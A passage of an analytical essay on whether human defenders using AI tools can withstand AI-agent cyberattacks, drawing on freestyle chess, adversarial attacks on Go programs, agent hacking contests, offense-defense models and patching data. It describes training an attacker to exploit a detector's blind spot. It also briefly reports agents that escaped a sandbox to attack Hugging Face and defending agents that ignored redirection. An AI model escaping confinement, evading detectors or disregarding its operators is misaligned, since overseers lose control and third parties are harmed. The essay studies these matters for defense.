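Cramton and Stephen described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, based on their own experience or on what the programs agreed on. Each of them explored different lines, and they compared the evaluations of two programs, Shredder and Fritz, whose tendencies they knew well. In the third game of the final, they chose an opening that Stephen had tried in hundreds of computer games. By the sixteenth move they had more time on the clock than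 they started with, while their opponent, Dobrov, was down to about 54 minutes. Later they rejected a move that almost every program ranked first, because they wanted to drive Dobrov's queen to a worse square, and they went on to win.

Their method was weakest in very complicated positions, where they did not have enough time to settle on an answer. This brought them close to losing one earlier match.

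Kasparov concluded that weak players with a good process could beat both a strong computer alone and stronger players who used their computers less well. This is about the best result for people who rely on tools in any of these contests. On this evidence, the hospital's administrator would need to have rehearsed and to know what each security program tends to get wrong, but would not need to be a better hacker than the intruder. However, the evidence comes from one tournament, played with programs much weaker than today's.

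### When the person became the weak part

Playchess hosted eight of these tournaments between 2005 and 2008. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that a team of people and machines consistently came first, even though the programs were already stronger than any human player. However, ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* describes the winner of the second event as a team running Hydra's hardware, so it is hard to say how much its human members contributed.

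The sixth event, in 2007, had 112 entrants. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (ChessBase, 2007) reported that a 32-processor machine called Mission Control, playing on its own, came first in the qualifying stage. It came only sixth in the final. *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that Vasik Rajlich won with his wife Iweta, an international master. Rajlich had written Rybka, one of the strongest programs of the time, so he does not represent users of purchased software, such as hospital administrators, well.

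Tournament results depend on a few games, so it also helps to look at the quality of the moves. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* uses a later chess program to evaluate 850 performances from the eight tournaments and 849 by computers playing alone in the same years. Of the 100 performances that most often matched the program's top choice, 85 came from freestyle players. However, the freestyle players' errors were slightly larger on average than the computers'. Some of the computers had longer time limits, which makes the comparison a little unfair to the freestyle players.

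When people played chess with the help of programs, the human role shrank over time. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used a program to catch blunders. Later players let the programs propose moves and chose among them. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* dates the turning point to about 2007, after which the winner was increasingly the side whose human made no mistakes, even trivial ones such as clicking on the wrong square. In *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, Ozymandias, a participant in a 2017 event, excluded some games as blunders when calculating results, and most of those blunders were mouse slips.

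In an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, published by chess24 (2017), Kasparov said he thought, with qualifications, that a person with a set of programs was still better than the strongest program alone. By 2024 software had taken over even the job of deciding which program to trust, according to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024).

Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated such teams to study where the benefit comes from. They paired Maia, a program that imitates human players rated about 1900, with Leela, a program that learned by playing itself. When the two chose different moves, a "manager" program picked between them. Against the same opponent, Maia alone scored 40 percent and a similarly strong version of Leela scored 35 percent. With a very strong chess program as manager, the team scored about 50 percent. The team scored 54 percent with a different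 manager, which had learned from game results when to rely on each partner and made its choices without access to the proposed moves.

The two researchers then gave Maia stronger and stronger partners. At the first step up, both managers still did slightly better than Leela alone, but at later steps neither did. A manager that could simulate how each choice would play out still gained a lot from Maia, although it rarely chose Maia's move. The weaker partner was still sometimes right, but realistic managers could not tell when.

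A person who reviews the plans of a very capable security tool has the same problem. If the tool is right far more often than the reviewer, most of the reviewer's vetoes will be mistakes, and the reviewer can't tell at the time which few are valuable. The comparison with chess is too pessimistic in one respect, because in chess the human and the engine both see the whole board. A system administrator may know that a surgeon is halfway through an operation that depends on a server, even though no log records it. A reviewer with that kind of knowledge can add something even to a tool that is much better at security.

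### Draws and odds

The hospital only has to avoid losing anything that matters; it does not have to defeat the intruder. In chess the nearest equivalent is a draw, which players with good tools can usually secure in correspondence games. They have days for each move, and the international federation does not forbid computers. Nearly every game in recent world championship finals has ended in a draw. Even in the much faster 2017 event, 89 percent of games were drawn, according to Ozymandias.

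Chess starts from a balanced position, and a player can be somewhat worse off for a whole game without losing. With enough time and a good program to catch mistakes, the weaker side can usually avoid falling far enough behind to lose. A hospital creates a similar margin for error if an intruder who takes over one laptop still cannot reach the backups.

The draws are weaker evidence about an opponent with far better AI. Both players in a correspondence game can run one of the strongest programs available, so they differ mostly in skill, preparation and hardware. The result fits Christiano's assumption that defenders have AI similar to the attacker's. It doesn't show what would happen to a hospital if an intruder's system were several years ahead of its own.

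Games at odds, in which the stronger side starts with a handicap, come closer to that situation. If a head start is worth h rating points, the weaker side's expected score becomes

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − h)/400))

With a rating gap of 800 points, the weaker player scores about 1 percent without help, 9 percent with a head start worth 400 points, and 50 percent with one worth 800. Specially trained versions of Leela have beaten grandmasters in fast games after starting without a knight, a handicap that would normally decide a game between two grandmasters. So a large material advantage may not offset the gap, at least when the person has little time. The extra knight would probably be worth more in longer games, because the person would have more time to avoid the tricks the machine needs to win it back.

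Another way to help the weaker side is to change what counts as winning. Kasparov suggested to Cowen that Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, might have a chance in a ten-game match against a computer if he needed only one win to take the match. If Carlsen had a 2 percent chance of winning each game, and the games were independent, his chance of winning at least one of the ten would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent.

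An intruder who can retry without penalty can fail many times and still succeed. A hospital can improve its own position by deciding which losses it can tolerate. For example, a backup disk in a locked cupboard keeps an intruder from destroying the records, but not from publishing them.

### A flaw in superhuman Go programs

In Go, a person without a computer at the board has defeated programs that top professionals cannot beat, by using a weakness that another program had found. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, a freely available program. Researchers trained a second program only to beat KataGo, by playing repeatedly against a fixed copy of it. The attacker won more than 97 percent of games at settings where KataGo is superhuman.

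The attacker won by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group and then surrounding the ring, not by playing good Go in general. KataGo consistently failed to defend the ring in time, although a competent human player would see the danger.

One of the researchers, a Go expert but not a professional, learned the method and used it by hand. The researcher won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, then the strongest program available on a popular Go server. The researcher also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 search steps ("visits") per move. In one game the researcher won after giving JBXKata005 nine extra stones at the start, usually the largest handicap in Go.

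The attack was slow. In one of the published games, the researcher had set up the frame of the trap by move 41 and a loose encirclement by move 133, and captured the ring at move 237. The program had about 50 turns of its own between the encirclement and the capture. More speed would not have helped, because the program did not detect the threat.

KataGo's developer tried to repair the flaw by adding positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the results. Against the December 2023 version, a retrained attacker won 65 percent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. The developer added more examples in February 2024. Another retrained attacker then won 56 percent of games against the May version, even when KataGo used 65,536 visits. The new attackers used traps with different shapes, which people find easy to handle. The repairs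 lowered the attackers' win rate and may have reduced the range of attacks that work, but a new variant succeeded each time.

This is encouraging for people facing a stronger machine, because a system that is superhuman on average can still have a weakness that a person can exploit. But the researchers needed a copy of KataGo to practise against. A hospital doesn't have a copy of a gang's private agent, though a security company could practise against an agent built on an openly released model. If the company found a weakness, it could build a rule or decoy that exploits it and give that to every client.

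The same result shows the risk of letting a detector decide alone. Intruders can buy the detector a hospital uses, practise against it for months, and arrive with an attack it misses, as the ring did in Go. The risk is as great for a defensive agent as for a tool, and probably greater if nobody checks what the agent does. A person who glances at the screen may notice something obviously wrong that the machine has missed, even if that person's judgment is usually worse than the machine's.

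### Hacking contests between programs and people

Computer security has also had contests between people and machines. In 2016, DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, held the Cyber Grand Challenge, in which seven programs attacked and defended software without human help. The winner, Mayhem, then entered the contest at the DEF CON hacking conference against some of the best human teams in the world and finished last. Because Mayhem came before language models, its defeat is weak evidence about current agents.

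In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, teams built systems that searched real software for flaws and wrote patches, with no opponent trying to break in at the same time. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, reports that the systems in the final found 86 percent of the flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code, at about $152 a task. They patched most of the planted flaws they found, and also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted.

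People can use such a system as a bounded tool, like the patch-writing tool in the national response center. At $152 a task, the system might well cost less than the time engineers spend testing each repair. The result doesn't cover cases where an attacker is already exploiting the flaw while the engineers test.

Direct contests between AI and human teams have also resumed. In 2025 the training company Hack The Box ran an "AI vs Human" contest in which both worked through fixed security puzzles. CAI, an agent framework from the company Alias Robotics, came first among the AI teams and ranked in the top 5 percent. Mayoral-Vilches, who works at Alias Robotics, says CAI has cost up to a hundred times less than people in such contests. He also notes that the leading agents still operate with people involved, so an AI team can be hard to distinguish from a mixed one. Because fixed puzzles don't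 respond to an attacker, a good score is better evidence of an agent's skill at finding flaws than of its chances against a defender.

### Agents attacking and defending the same machines

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran a contest with live opponents. In each of 23 matches, two teams received identical machines containing security flaws. Each team had one AI agent to attack the other team's machine and another to defend its own. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent could log in to its machine with full control, while the attacking agent got only the address of its target. Each match lasted 15 minutes.

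The 23 matches produced 46 team results.

| Result | Teams out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker got into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender patched a flaw and services stayed fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| As above, and the opponent never got in | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders patched flaws nearly twice as often as attackers got in, and a gap this large would appear only about 2 percent of the time if the true rates were equal. But this doesn't show that defense is easier, because patching one flaw does not make a machine secure, and a patch may stop the machine from doing its job. Of the 25 teams that patched something, 14 lost some availability during the match. The defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote logins.

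The defenders' advantage disappeared when Balassone and colleagues required full availability. They call the result near-parity, which is a slightly stronger claim than the data support. With so few matches, the gap between the attackers' success rate and the defenders' under the strictest standard could plausibly be anything from 4 percentage points in the defenders' favor to 30 in the attackers' favor. Attackers failed to get into 33 of the 46 machines, but only 7 machines met that standard, so most of the machines that stayed safe did so without a complete defense. In those cases, the attacker may have run out of time or missed the flaw.

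Twelve matches ended in draws, and availability also decided ten of the other eleven. In those ten, both teams scored the same number of attack points, and the team whose services were more available won. Bad patches can't explain all of the lost availability, because in two matches it fell on both machines although neither team had patched a flaw or broken into the other's machine.

In a match on a machine called Opera, the defending agent made careful repairs. It found a service that ran a script in debugging mode, which would let an outsider run commands. It saved a copy of the script, removed the debugging option and restarted the service. It also repaired two other flaws, kept the services fully available and let nobody in.

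Nobody in these matches had to approve a patch, so the study does not directly test people with tools against agents. It does show that a large part of the defender's job remains undone even without an approval step. A bounded tool allowed to change only the flawed program, and not the login settings, couldn't have made one of the agents' typical mistakes. A person reviewing the change might also have caught the mistake, if the review fitted into the 15 minutes.

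The study has other limits. People sometimes had to redirect the agents, which did not always comply. The attacking agents had trouble with a standard tool for controlling a machine remotely, which may have made attack look harder than it is. Alias Robotics develops CAI, so it has an interest in concluding that defenders should adopt it. Newer models are also much more capable than Claude Sonnet 4, and the improvement might help one side more than the other.

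Attackers also rarely succeeded in a later set of matches. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) describes 20-minute contests on ten machines, in which teams using a model called alias1 played teams using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. Unlike these teams, a real intruder who fails in 20 minutes can come back the next day.

### What carries over to a real network

Contests give both sides equal forces and the same rules. In Hack The Box's matches, the attacking agents had instructions not to crash services, and chess players may not bribe an opponent's assistant. A gang attacking a hospital doesn't have these limits, so it can phone the night staff, buy a stolen password, or use a hundred agents against one administrator. Defenders can also do things that a contest wouldn't allow, such as unplugging a machine or asking the police to seize a server.

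Defenders can also set many of the conditions before an attack. The amateurs in 2005 could steer Dobrov toward an opening they had studied, but they had to begin with the same pieces and starting position as he did. A hospital decides long before an attack which machines can reach the laboratory server and where to keep its backups. It can also fix flaws in advance, while the agents in the 15-minute matches had to look for them under attack. Contests therefore make defense look harder than it is for a well-prepared defender in real life. A hospital with a neglected network, including forgotten machines and old software, starts at a disadvantage.

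Staying attentive is harder for a real defender than for a chess player in a tournament. Cramton and Stephen gave every game their full effort, and ChessBase quotes them as saying they were physically and mentally exhausted after each one. The hospital's administrator has to stay ready through months when nothing happens, and may then face several intrusions at once.

The largest difference is that chess players take turns, while an intruder doesn't wait. However fast a chess program is, it has to wait for its human opponent to move, and only this wait gives the person time to choose. In the 105 seconds that a freestyle team had for an average move, the agents at Hugging Face would have taken nine or ten actions at their Saturday pace.

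A pre-authorized rule can give the defender back something like a turn in chess. If software isolates the nurse's laptop as soon as the detector flags it, the intruder can do nothing more to the network from that laptop while the administrator reads the evidence and decides what to do next. This works only if the intruder has no other foothold in the network.

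## The balance of attack and defense, and fixing flaws first

A rule that isolates the nurse's laptop helps only once an intruder is inside. The hospital could also have repaired the old flaw in its server weeks earlier, and the intruder would then have needed another way to reach the backups. How far defenders can rely on such preparation depends on the offense-defense balance, which compares what an attacker must spend to succeed with what a defender must spend to stop the attack.

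### Why either side may have the advantage

The many-to-one problem, in which an attacker needs only one opening, can give attackers a large advantage. Suppose the hospital runs 200 programs, and each has a 1 percent chance of having a flaw the intruder can use. The chance that at least one program has such a flaw is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. The intruder can also try one program after another and ignore the failures.

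Defenders, however, own the system. The company that makes a program can read its source code, test it millions of times and change it. The hospital's staff have the logs and know what an ordinary night looks like, while an intruder must learn the network as it goes and may leave a record with every probe. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) notes that owners can also slow things down, for example by limiting how fast data leaves the network or locking an account after several failed logins. Attackers often move more slowly than they could, because fast activity sets off alerts.

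No single defender has all of these advantages. The hospital has the logs but did not write most of its software, so it has to wait for each maker to repair its product. If a maker has gone out of business, perhaps nobody will repair it. When a program is open source, anyone may read its code, so attackers can study it as closely as its owners can.

### How the balance changes with spending

Attack may be easier when both sides spend little and harder when both spend a lot. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied this possibility for several kinds of conflict in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* They saw no reason for the balance to be a fixed ratio, as earlier writers had often described it. With a fixed ratio, if an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, then $6 million should beat $2 million. But a wall along half a border is nearly useless, because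 the attacker can walk around it, so doubling the wall's length much more than doubles its value.

They applied the idea to zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defenders don't. Suppose a system has N flaws. The attacker makes enough effort to find A of them and the defenders make enough to find D, with neither number above N. If both sides find flaws at random, the attacker should expect to have

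A × (N − D) / N

zero days. The fraction is the share of flaws that the defenders have missed.

If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker should have 9 zero days, because the two sides will mostly have found different flaws. If each finds 50, the attacker should have 25. The number falls back to 9 if each finds 90, and to zero if each finds all 100. Extra effort by both sides therefore helps the attacker until each has found half the flaws, and helps the defenders after that.

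The effort an attacker needs for a single success changes even more. When defenders have found 50 of the 100 flaws, an attacker has to find only 2 to expect one that they missed, which takes a twenty-fifth of the defenders' effort. When they have found 90, it has to find 10. When they have found 99, it has to find all 100, which takes slightly more effort than defense.

This answers an argument that Garfinkel and Dafoe attribute to the security researcher Eric Rescorla. He argued that looking for flaws does little to reduce the number available to an attacker, because the attacker is unlikely to find the same ones as the defender. The argument holds when each side has found 10 flaws out of 100, but not when each has found 90.

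The model makes some strong assumptions. Nobody adds new flaws while the search goes on, although real programmers do so every week. Defenders also benefit as soon as they find a flaw, as if finding it and fixing it were the same thing. Suppose instead that they fix only a share r of the flaws they find. The number of flaws that the attacker can use becomes

A × (N − rD) / N

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Usable by the attacker if defenders fix all they find | Usable by the attacker if defenders fix 26% |
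|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 44 |
| 90 | 9 | 69 |
| 100 | 0 | 74 |

In the right-hand column, the advantage never shifts toward defense. In this version of the model, the attacker's total eventually falls only if defenders fix more than half of the flaws they find, and it reaches zero only if they fix all of them. Better AI for finding flaws could therefore help attackers indefinitely if repair doesn't keep up.

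### Why there is no single balance

Missile attacks on a warship are different. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect more spending on both sides to favor the attacker, however much they already spend. If the ship fires one interceptor at each missile and each interceptor works 90 percent of the time, an attack with 10 missiles scores one hit on average, and an attack with 100 scores ten. The defenders could prevent this only by filling the air around the ship with interceptors, but the interceptors would get in one another's way. Large swarms of defensive drones might manage it, since they can hover and coordinate.

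For this reason, Garfinkel and Dafoe prefer to speak of "an" offense-defense balance rather than "the" balance, and to define it for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of opponents. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) makes the related point that even a very good AI system may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one designed.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) says that people use "offense-defense balance" to mean the incentive to attack, the amount each side spends, the damage done and several other things. It says that even with an agreed definition, asking which side has the advantage is "probably not so useful", because the right policy is to push the balance toward defense whichever side is ahead.

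That is good advice for choosing among defensive projects, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to rely on tools at all. That decision requires knowing how large the attacker's advantage is in each kind of attack, and there are few measurements of this. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sorts the factors that might tilt the balance but leaves measuring them to later research.

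The hospital faces several balances of attack and defense at once. The intruder used a stolen password to get in and a software flaw to go further. Perfect software would have stopped the second step but not the first.

### Repair takes the contest off the clock

A defender responding to an intrusion may have only minutes, but repairing a flaw in advance allows much more time. Suppose a software company finds the flaw in March, its engineers test a patch, and the hospital installs it in May. An agent that arrives in June cannot use that flaw, however fast it is. If the process took six weeks, the administrator's 20-minute approval took up about 0.03 percent of that time. People can direct the search, debate the results and stop work overnight without losing the benefit.

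Defenders still have to repair each flaw before an attacker finds it, but they have weeks or months to do so. They have less time once a patch comes out, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. A hospital that waits too long to install the patch may be worse off than if nobody had published it.

To see how complete the repairs must be, suppose the hospital's software contains 100 flaws. Defenders search first and fix what they find. An attacker then finds each remaining flaw with probability 0.2, independently of the others. If n flaws remain, the attacker finds at least one with probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ.

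| Flaws defenders find | Share of those they fix | Flaws remaining | Chance the attacker finds at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 100% | 10 | 89% |
| 99 | 100% | 1 | 20% |
| 90 | 90% | 19 | 99% |
| 90 | 26% | 77 | Over 99.9% |
| 99 | 26% | 74 | Over 99.9% |

An attacker is still very likely to succeed when defenders find 90 percent of the flaws, and finding the last nine matters much more than finding the nine before them. But when defenders fix only 26 percent of what they find, a better search barely helps, since finding 99 of 100 flaws rather than 90 leaves 74 open instead of 77.

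These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the attacker finds each flaw independently of the others. Suppose the ten flaws in the first row are all of one kind, and the attacker has a 20 percent chance of knowing how to find that kind. It then finds either all ten or none, so its chance of finding at least one is 20 percent instead of 89 percent, although the average number it finds is still two.

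The two sides may also find the same flaws if they use similar AI systems. Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that this overlap favors defenders, because the attacker keeps finding flaws the defenders already know. This is true if the defenders have fixed those flaws. In the fourth row, about 67 flaws are known but not yet fixed, and an attacker with a similar system would find those more easily than the average flaw.

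An attacker who finds a flaw may also be unable to use it to reach the backups. Some flaws are on machines that an outsider can't reach, and others are useful only in combination. A hospital that keeps its backups on a separate network can survive with a few flaws unrepaired, so a 20 percent chance of discovery may be tolerable.

### What early access has achieved

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early use of Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models before long, perhaps without the same care, and wanted important software fixed first. The program started with about 50 organisations, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more would join.

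According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Anthropic model two versions before. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Outside security firms, and sometimes Anthropic's own staff, checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. About 91 percent were real flaws, but only 62 percent were as serious as the model had estimated.

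Open-source projects repaired their flaws much more slowly. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14 percent. Several maintainers said they were short of time, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic explained that most maintainers were still early in the 90 days its policy allows before it publishes a flaw, and that it was probably missing some patches that maintainers had released without announcing them.

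By November, the first of these explanations had weakened. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis of Anthropic's published figures, counted 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. Since September, the list had grown by nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. Even without the newest 12,000, which may be too recent to expect fixes, there were roughly 200 fixes for about 26,000 older findings.

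Defenders with early access fixed more than the 217 flaws counted. Mozilla alone fixed more than that in Firefox, so Anthropic's list evidently leaves out many of the flaws that partners repaired in their own products. Some findings needed no repair. VulnCheck counted about 1,650 duplicates and 419 that Anthropic had withdrawn. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not security flaws. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws and Anthropic sells the model, so neither is neutral, but they agree that repair is far behind discovery.

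The difference between Firefox and the open-source projects comes mostly from staffing. Mozilla employs engineers who know its code, while volunteers maintain many open-source projects in their spare time. Customers of Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and proposes fixes, used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic likewise attributes this largely to customers repairing their own programs.

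Companies can also pay to repair other people's code. The software company Red Hat and its owner IBM have committed $5 billion and 20,000 engineers to a project called Lightwell. Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* reports that the project has fixed over 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java libraries since June. That is about one fix for every 50 engineers, though the engineers also do other work, such as adapting each repair to the older versions that customers still run.

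As in the queue model of human approval, the backlog keeps growing if bug reports arrive faster than people can handle them. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes programs for receiving bug reports that closed because they couldn't keep up. Fixing flaws in advance still takes people, but they don't have to react within minutes. Because the work lasts for months, defenders have time to add more people, which they don't have when responding to an attack overnight.

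### Installing the patches

A patch protects the hospital only after somebody installs it. The best figures come from Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which draws on almost a hundred contributors. It covers flaws that a US government list identifies as already exploited by attackers, so organisations had strong reason to fix them quickly. In 2025 they fully fixed 26 percent of these flaws, down from 38 percent the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Over the same period, the median organisation had 50 percent more of these flaws to fix.

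The full report covers more than 13,000 organisations, according to CyberScoop. Blizine (2026), a technology site, reports that they partly fixed 58 percent of the flaws and left 16 percent untouched. A partial fix may leave only one forgotten server exposed, but that may be enough for an intruder to get in.

The Verizon data run from October 2024 to November 2025, before the strongest cyber models appeared, so they show how well organisations coped when there were fewer patches to install. The 26 percent figure also covers only the last stage of repair, installing the patch. If software makers wrote patches for 90 percent of the flaws that defenders found, and hospitals fully installed 26 percent of those patches, about 21 of every 90 flaws found would be closed.

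Exploiting a software flaw has become the most common way into a network. Verizon found that 31 percent of breaches began this way, compared with 13 percent that began with stolen or misused credentials. In healthcare, 20 percent began with a software flaw, 11 percent with credentials, and 14 percent with phishing. Better patching would therefore help hospitals, but most of their breaches start in other ways.

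How well an organisation defends itself depends on what it chooses to spend as well as on its skill. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that the hopeful results from scaling models apply only if companies invest in defense. If attackers spend more and an organisation spends nothing, the attackers gain. A small hospital with old equipment and two technicians may not benefit from Project Glasswing until its suppliers send patches and somebody has time to install them.

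### Removing whole kinds of flaw

Programmers can also avoid the cycle of finding and patching by making certain flaws impossible. Many serious flaws are errors in how a program uses memory, such as writing past the end of the space it has reserved. Older languages such as C allow these errors, while newer ones such as Rust reject most of them before the program runs. Developers have begun to use Rust in parts of Android, Windows and the Linux kernel. Still, 89 percent of organisations had to patch memory flaws in 2025, according to a summary of Verizon's data by the software company Passwork.

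In the flaw-pool example, rewriting leaves defenders fewer flaws to find. Suppose 40 of the 100 flaws are memory errors and a rewrite removes them all. If defenders then find and fix 90 percent of the other 60, 6 remain, and the attacker's chance of finding at least one falls from 89 to 74 percent. If defenders find and fix 99 percent, an average of 0.6 flaws remain, compared with 1 without the rewrite. This calculation leaves out mistakes of other kinds that the rewrite may introduce.

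Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program meets a precise specification of what it should do, for every possible input. Its users write the specification and construct the proof, and a computer checks the proof. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose developers completed such a proof in 2009. The proof leaves a faster attacker no flaws to find in what the specification covers.

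The proof shows only that the software meets its specification, which could be wrong, and it holds only if the hardware behaves as assumed. Proving even a small program correct has usually taken experts years. Verified software would still accept the nurse's stolen password, because the password is valid. But a hospital could benefit from verifying a few small, critical parts, such as the program that separates its backup network from everything else.

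Both methods suit people who use AI as a tool. An engineer can ask an AI system to translate a program or draft a proof, and a separate program then checks the result. If the result is a proof, the engineer doesn't have to trust the AI that wrote it. Engineers can do this work before an attack, but the hospital still has to install the new version.

### How long the head start lasts

Early access is valuable only while attackers lack the same ability. One measure of this head start is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, trail the best private models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute, estimated the gap at 4 to 7 months. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

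AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a single flaw, and on longer simulated attacks. On the short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as a private model released four months earlier. On a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 matched a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the longer attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and the simulated networks have no active defenders.

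Defenders can compare this gap with the time repairs take. If a maintainer uses the full 90 days to produce a patch, and a hospital then takes Verizon's median of 43 days to install it, the repair takes 133 days. That is a little over four months, longer than the shortest estimate of the head start. If the maintainer takes two weeks, Anthropic's average for serious flaws, the total is 57 days, well within that estimate. These totals leave out flaws that nobody repaired.

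The gap may be wider for the hardest work. AISI warned that its estimate doesn't show whether open models will soon repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and another private model, GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart. In that test, the open model Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at turning flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

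How long the head start lasts also depends on the attacker. A state that secretly builds its own models, or steals one, doesn't have to wait for an open release. A small gang has to wait, and may then need more time to learn to use the model well. Cost won't delay it much, since AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with the private model it matched.

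A new private model gives defenders another head start, since they can use it to search for flaws the last one missed. This helps only while better models can still improve the search. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* notes that once a field nears its performance ceiling, a lead gives little advantage, and the outcome depends on whether the technology favors attack or defense. For software flaws, the ceiling is finding all of them. At that point, the advantage goes to defenders if they have repaired what they found, and to attackers if most of the flaws remain unfixed.

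### The systems that find flaws are often agents

Modern AI systems that search large programs are autonomous agents, even though they run in a confined setting, because nobody approves each step. The software that Anthropic offers to security teams lets its model map the code, start more copies of itself to scan different parts, sort the results and write reports. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices, and developed a working way to forge the certificates that identify websites.

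People who argue that tools are enough have to concede that a defender who refused to use any agent would give up a very productive way of finding flaws. People could still ask a non-agentic system about one piece of code at a time, but they would probably cover less of the code, and the last few flaws matter most. Gwern's claim that agents outperform tools looks right for this task.

The concession covers agents that find flaws, but not agents that defend live networks. A flaw-finding agent works on a copy of the code and needs no access to the hospital's network. It only reports flaws, and engineers can reproduce each one before they change anything. A mistake wastes a few hours of someone's time but doesn't cut off the laboratory server. The agent's owners can also stop it whenever they like, because it doesn't have to be faster than an intruder.

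The confinement must also be secure. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a confined test of the same skills. An AI system that can find unknown flaws in a browser may also find them in the software that confines it. Its owners should run it on computers with no outside connection and watch what it does there as carefully as they read its reports.

Attackers can use the same ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that work on AI for defense can also speed up attacks, and may shift the balance in unpredictable ways. If thieves copied a flaw-finding model, they would have it before most of the flaws it had found were fixed.

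Companies can work through the backlog of repairs with confined agents and rules approved in advance, though they will be tempted to give agents the freedom to write, test and install each patch in thousands of hospitals without waiting for anyone. Writing patches is a reasonable job for a confined agent, and the systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge did it fairly well. Installing them doesn't require an agent. A hospital's administrator can approve a rule that installs signed patches from known suppliers on every office computer overnight, and can schedule the laboratory server's patches for a quiet afternoon.

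## Denying compute, hosting and payment to rogue agents

An agent that finds an unpatched server in the hospital is running on a computer somewhere else. It needs processors, a place to run them, a network connection and money. It has to get whatever its owner doesn't supply from companies that can refuse. Such a refusal is one form of interdiction, which means stopping the hostile agent itself instead of blocking its attacks one by one.

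### Who can refuse, and how quickly

An agent can send requests to a model that an AI company hosts, as the GTG-1002 group's software did with Claude, or it can run a downloadable model on machines it has rented or broken into. The AI company can stop the first kind of agent by closing the accounts it uses. The company has no control over the second kind, so defenders have to block the agent's network access, cut off its money or get the machine's owner to shut it down.

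| What the agent needs | Who can refuse it | Usual evidence | Power to refuse | Time, once somebody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hosted model | The AI company | Its own records of requests | Terms of service | Minutes |
| Rented processors | The cloud provider | Victims' complaints, stolen payment cards, odd usage | Terms of service, or a court order if the provider is unwilling | Minutes, or weeks with a court |
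| Hosting and web addresses | Hosting companies and domain registrars | Malicious files or traffic traced to an address | Contract or court order | Hours to weeks |
| Network access | Internet service providers | Traffic records | Contract or court order | Hours to weeks |
| Money | Banks, cryptocurrency exchanges, stablecoin issuers | Transaction records, victims' reports | Laws on money laundering and sanctions, seizure warrants | Minutes for a freeze |

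These times are rough estimates, and deciding to cut off an agent usually takes longer than doing it. The hospital's logs may show only a network address that belongs to a cloud company. The company's staff have to check the complaint, because otherwise anyone could use forged logs to get a competitor cut off. So refusing service will rarely save the hospital on the night of the attack, though it may stop the same agent from attacking another hospital the following week.

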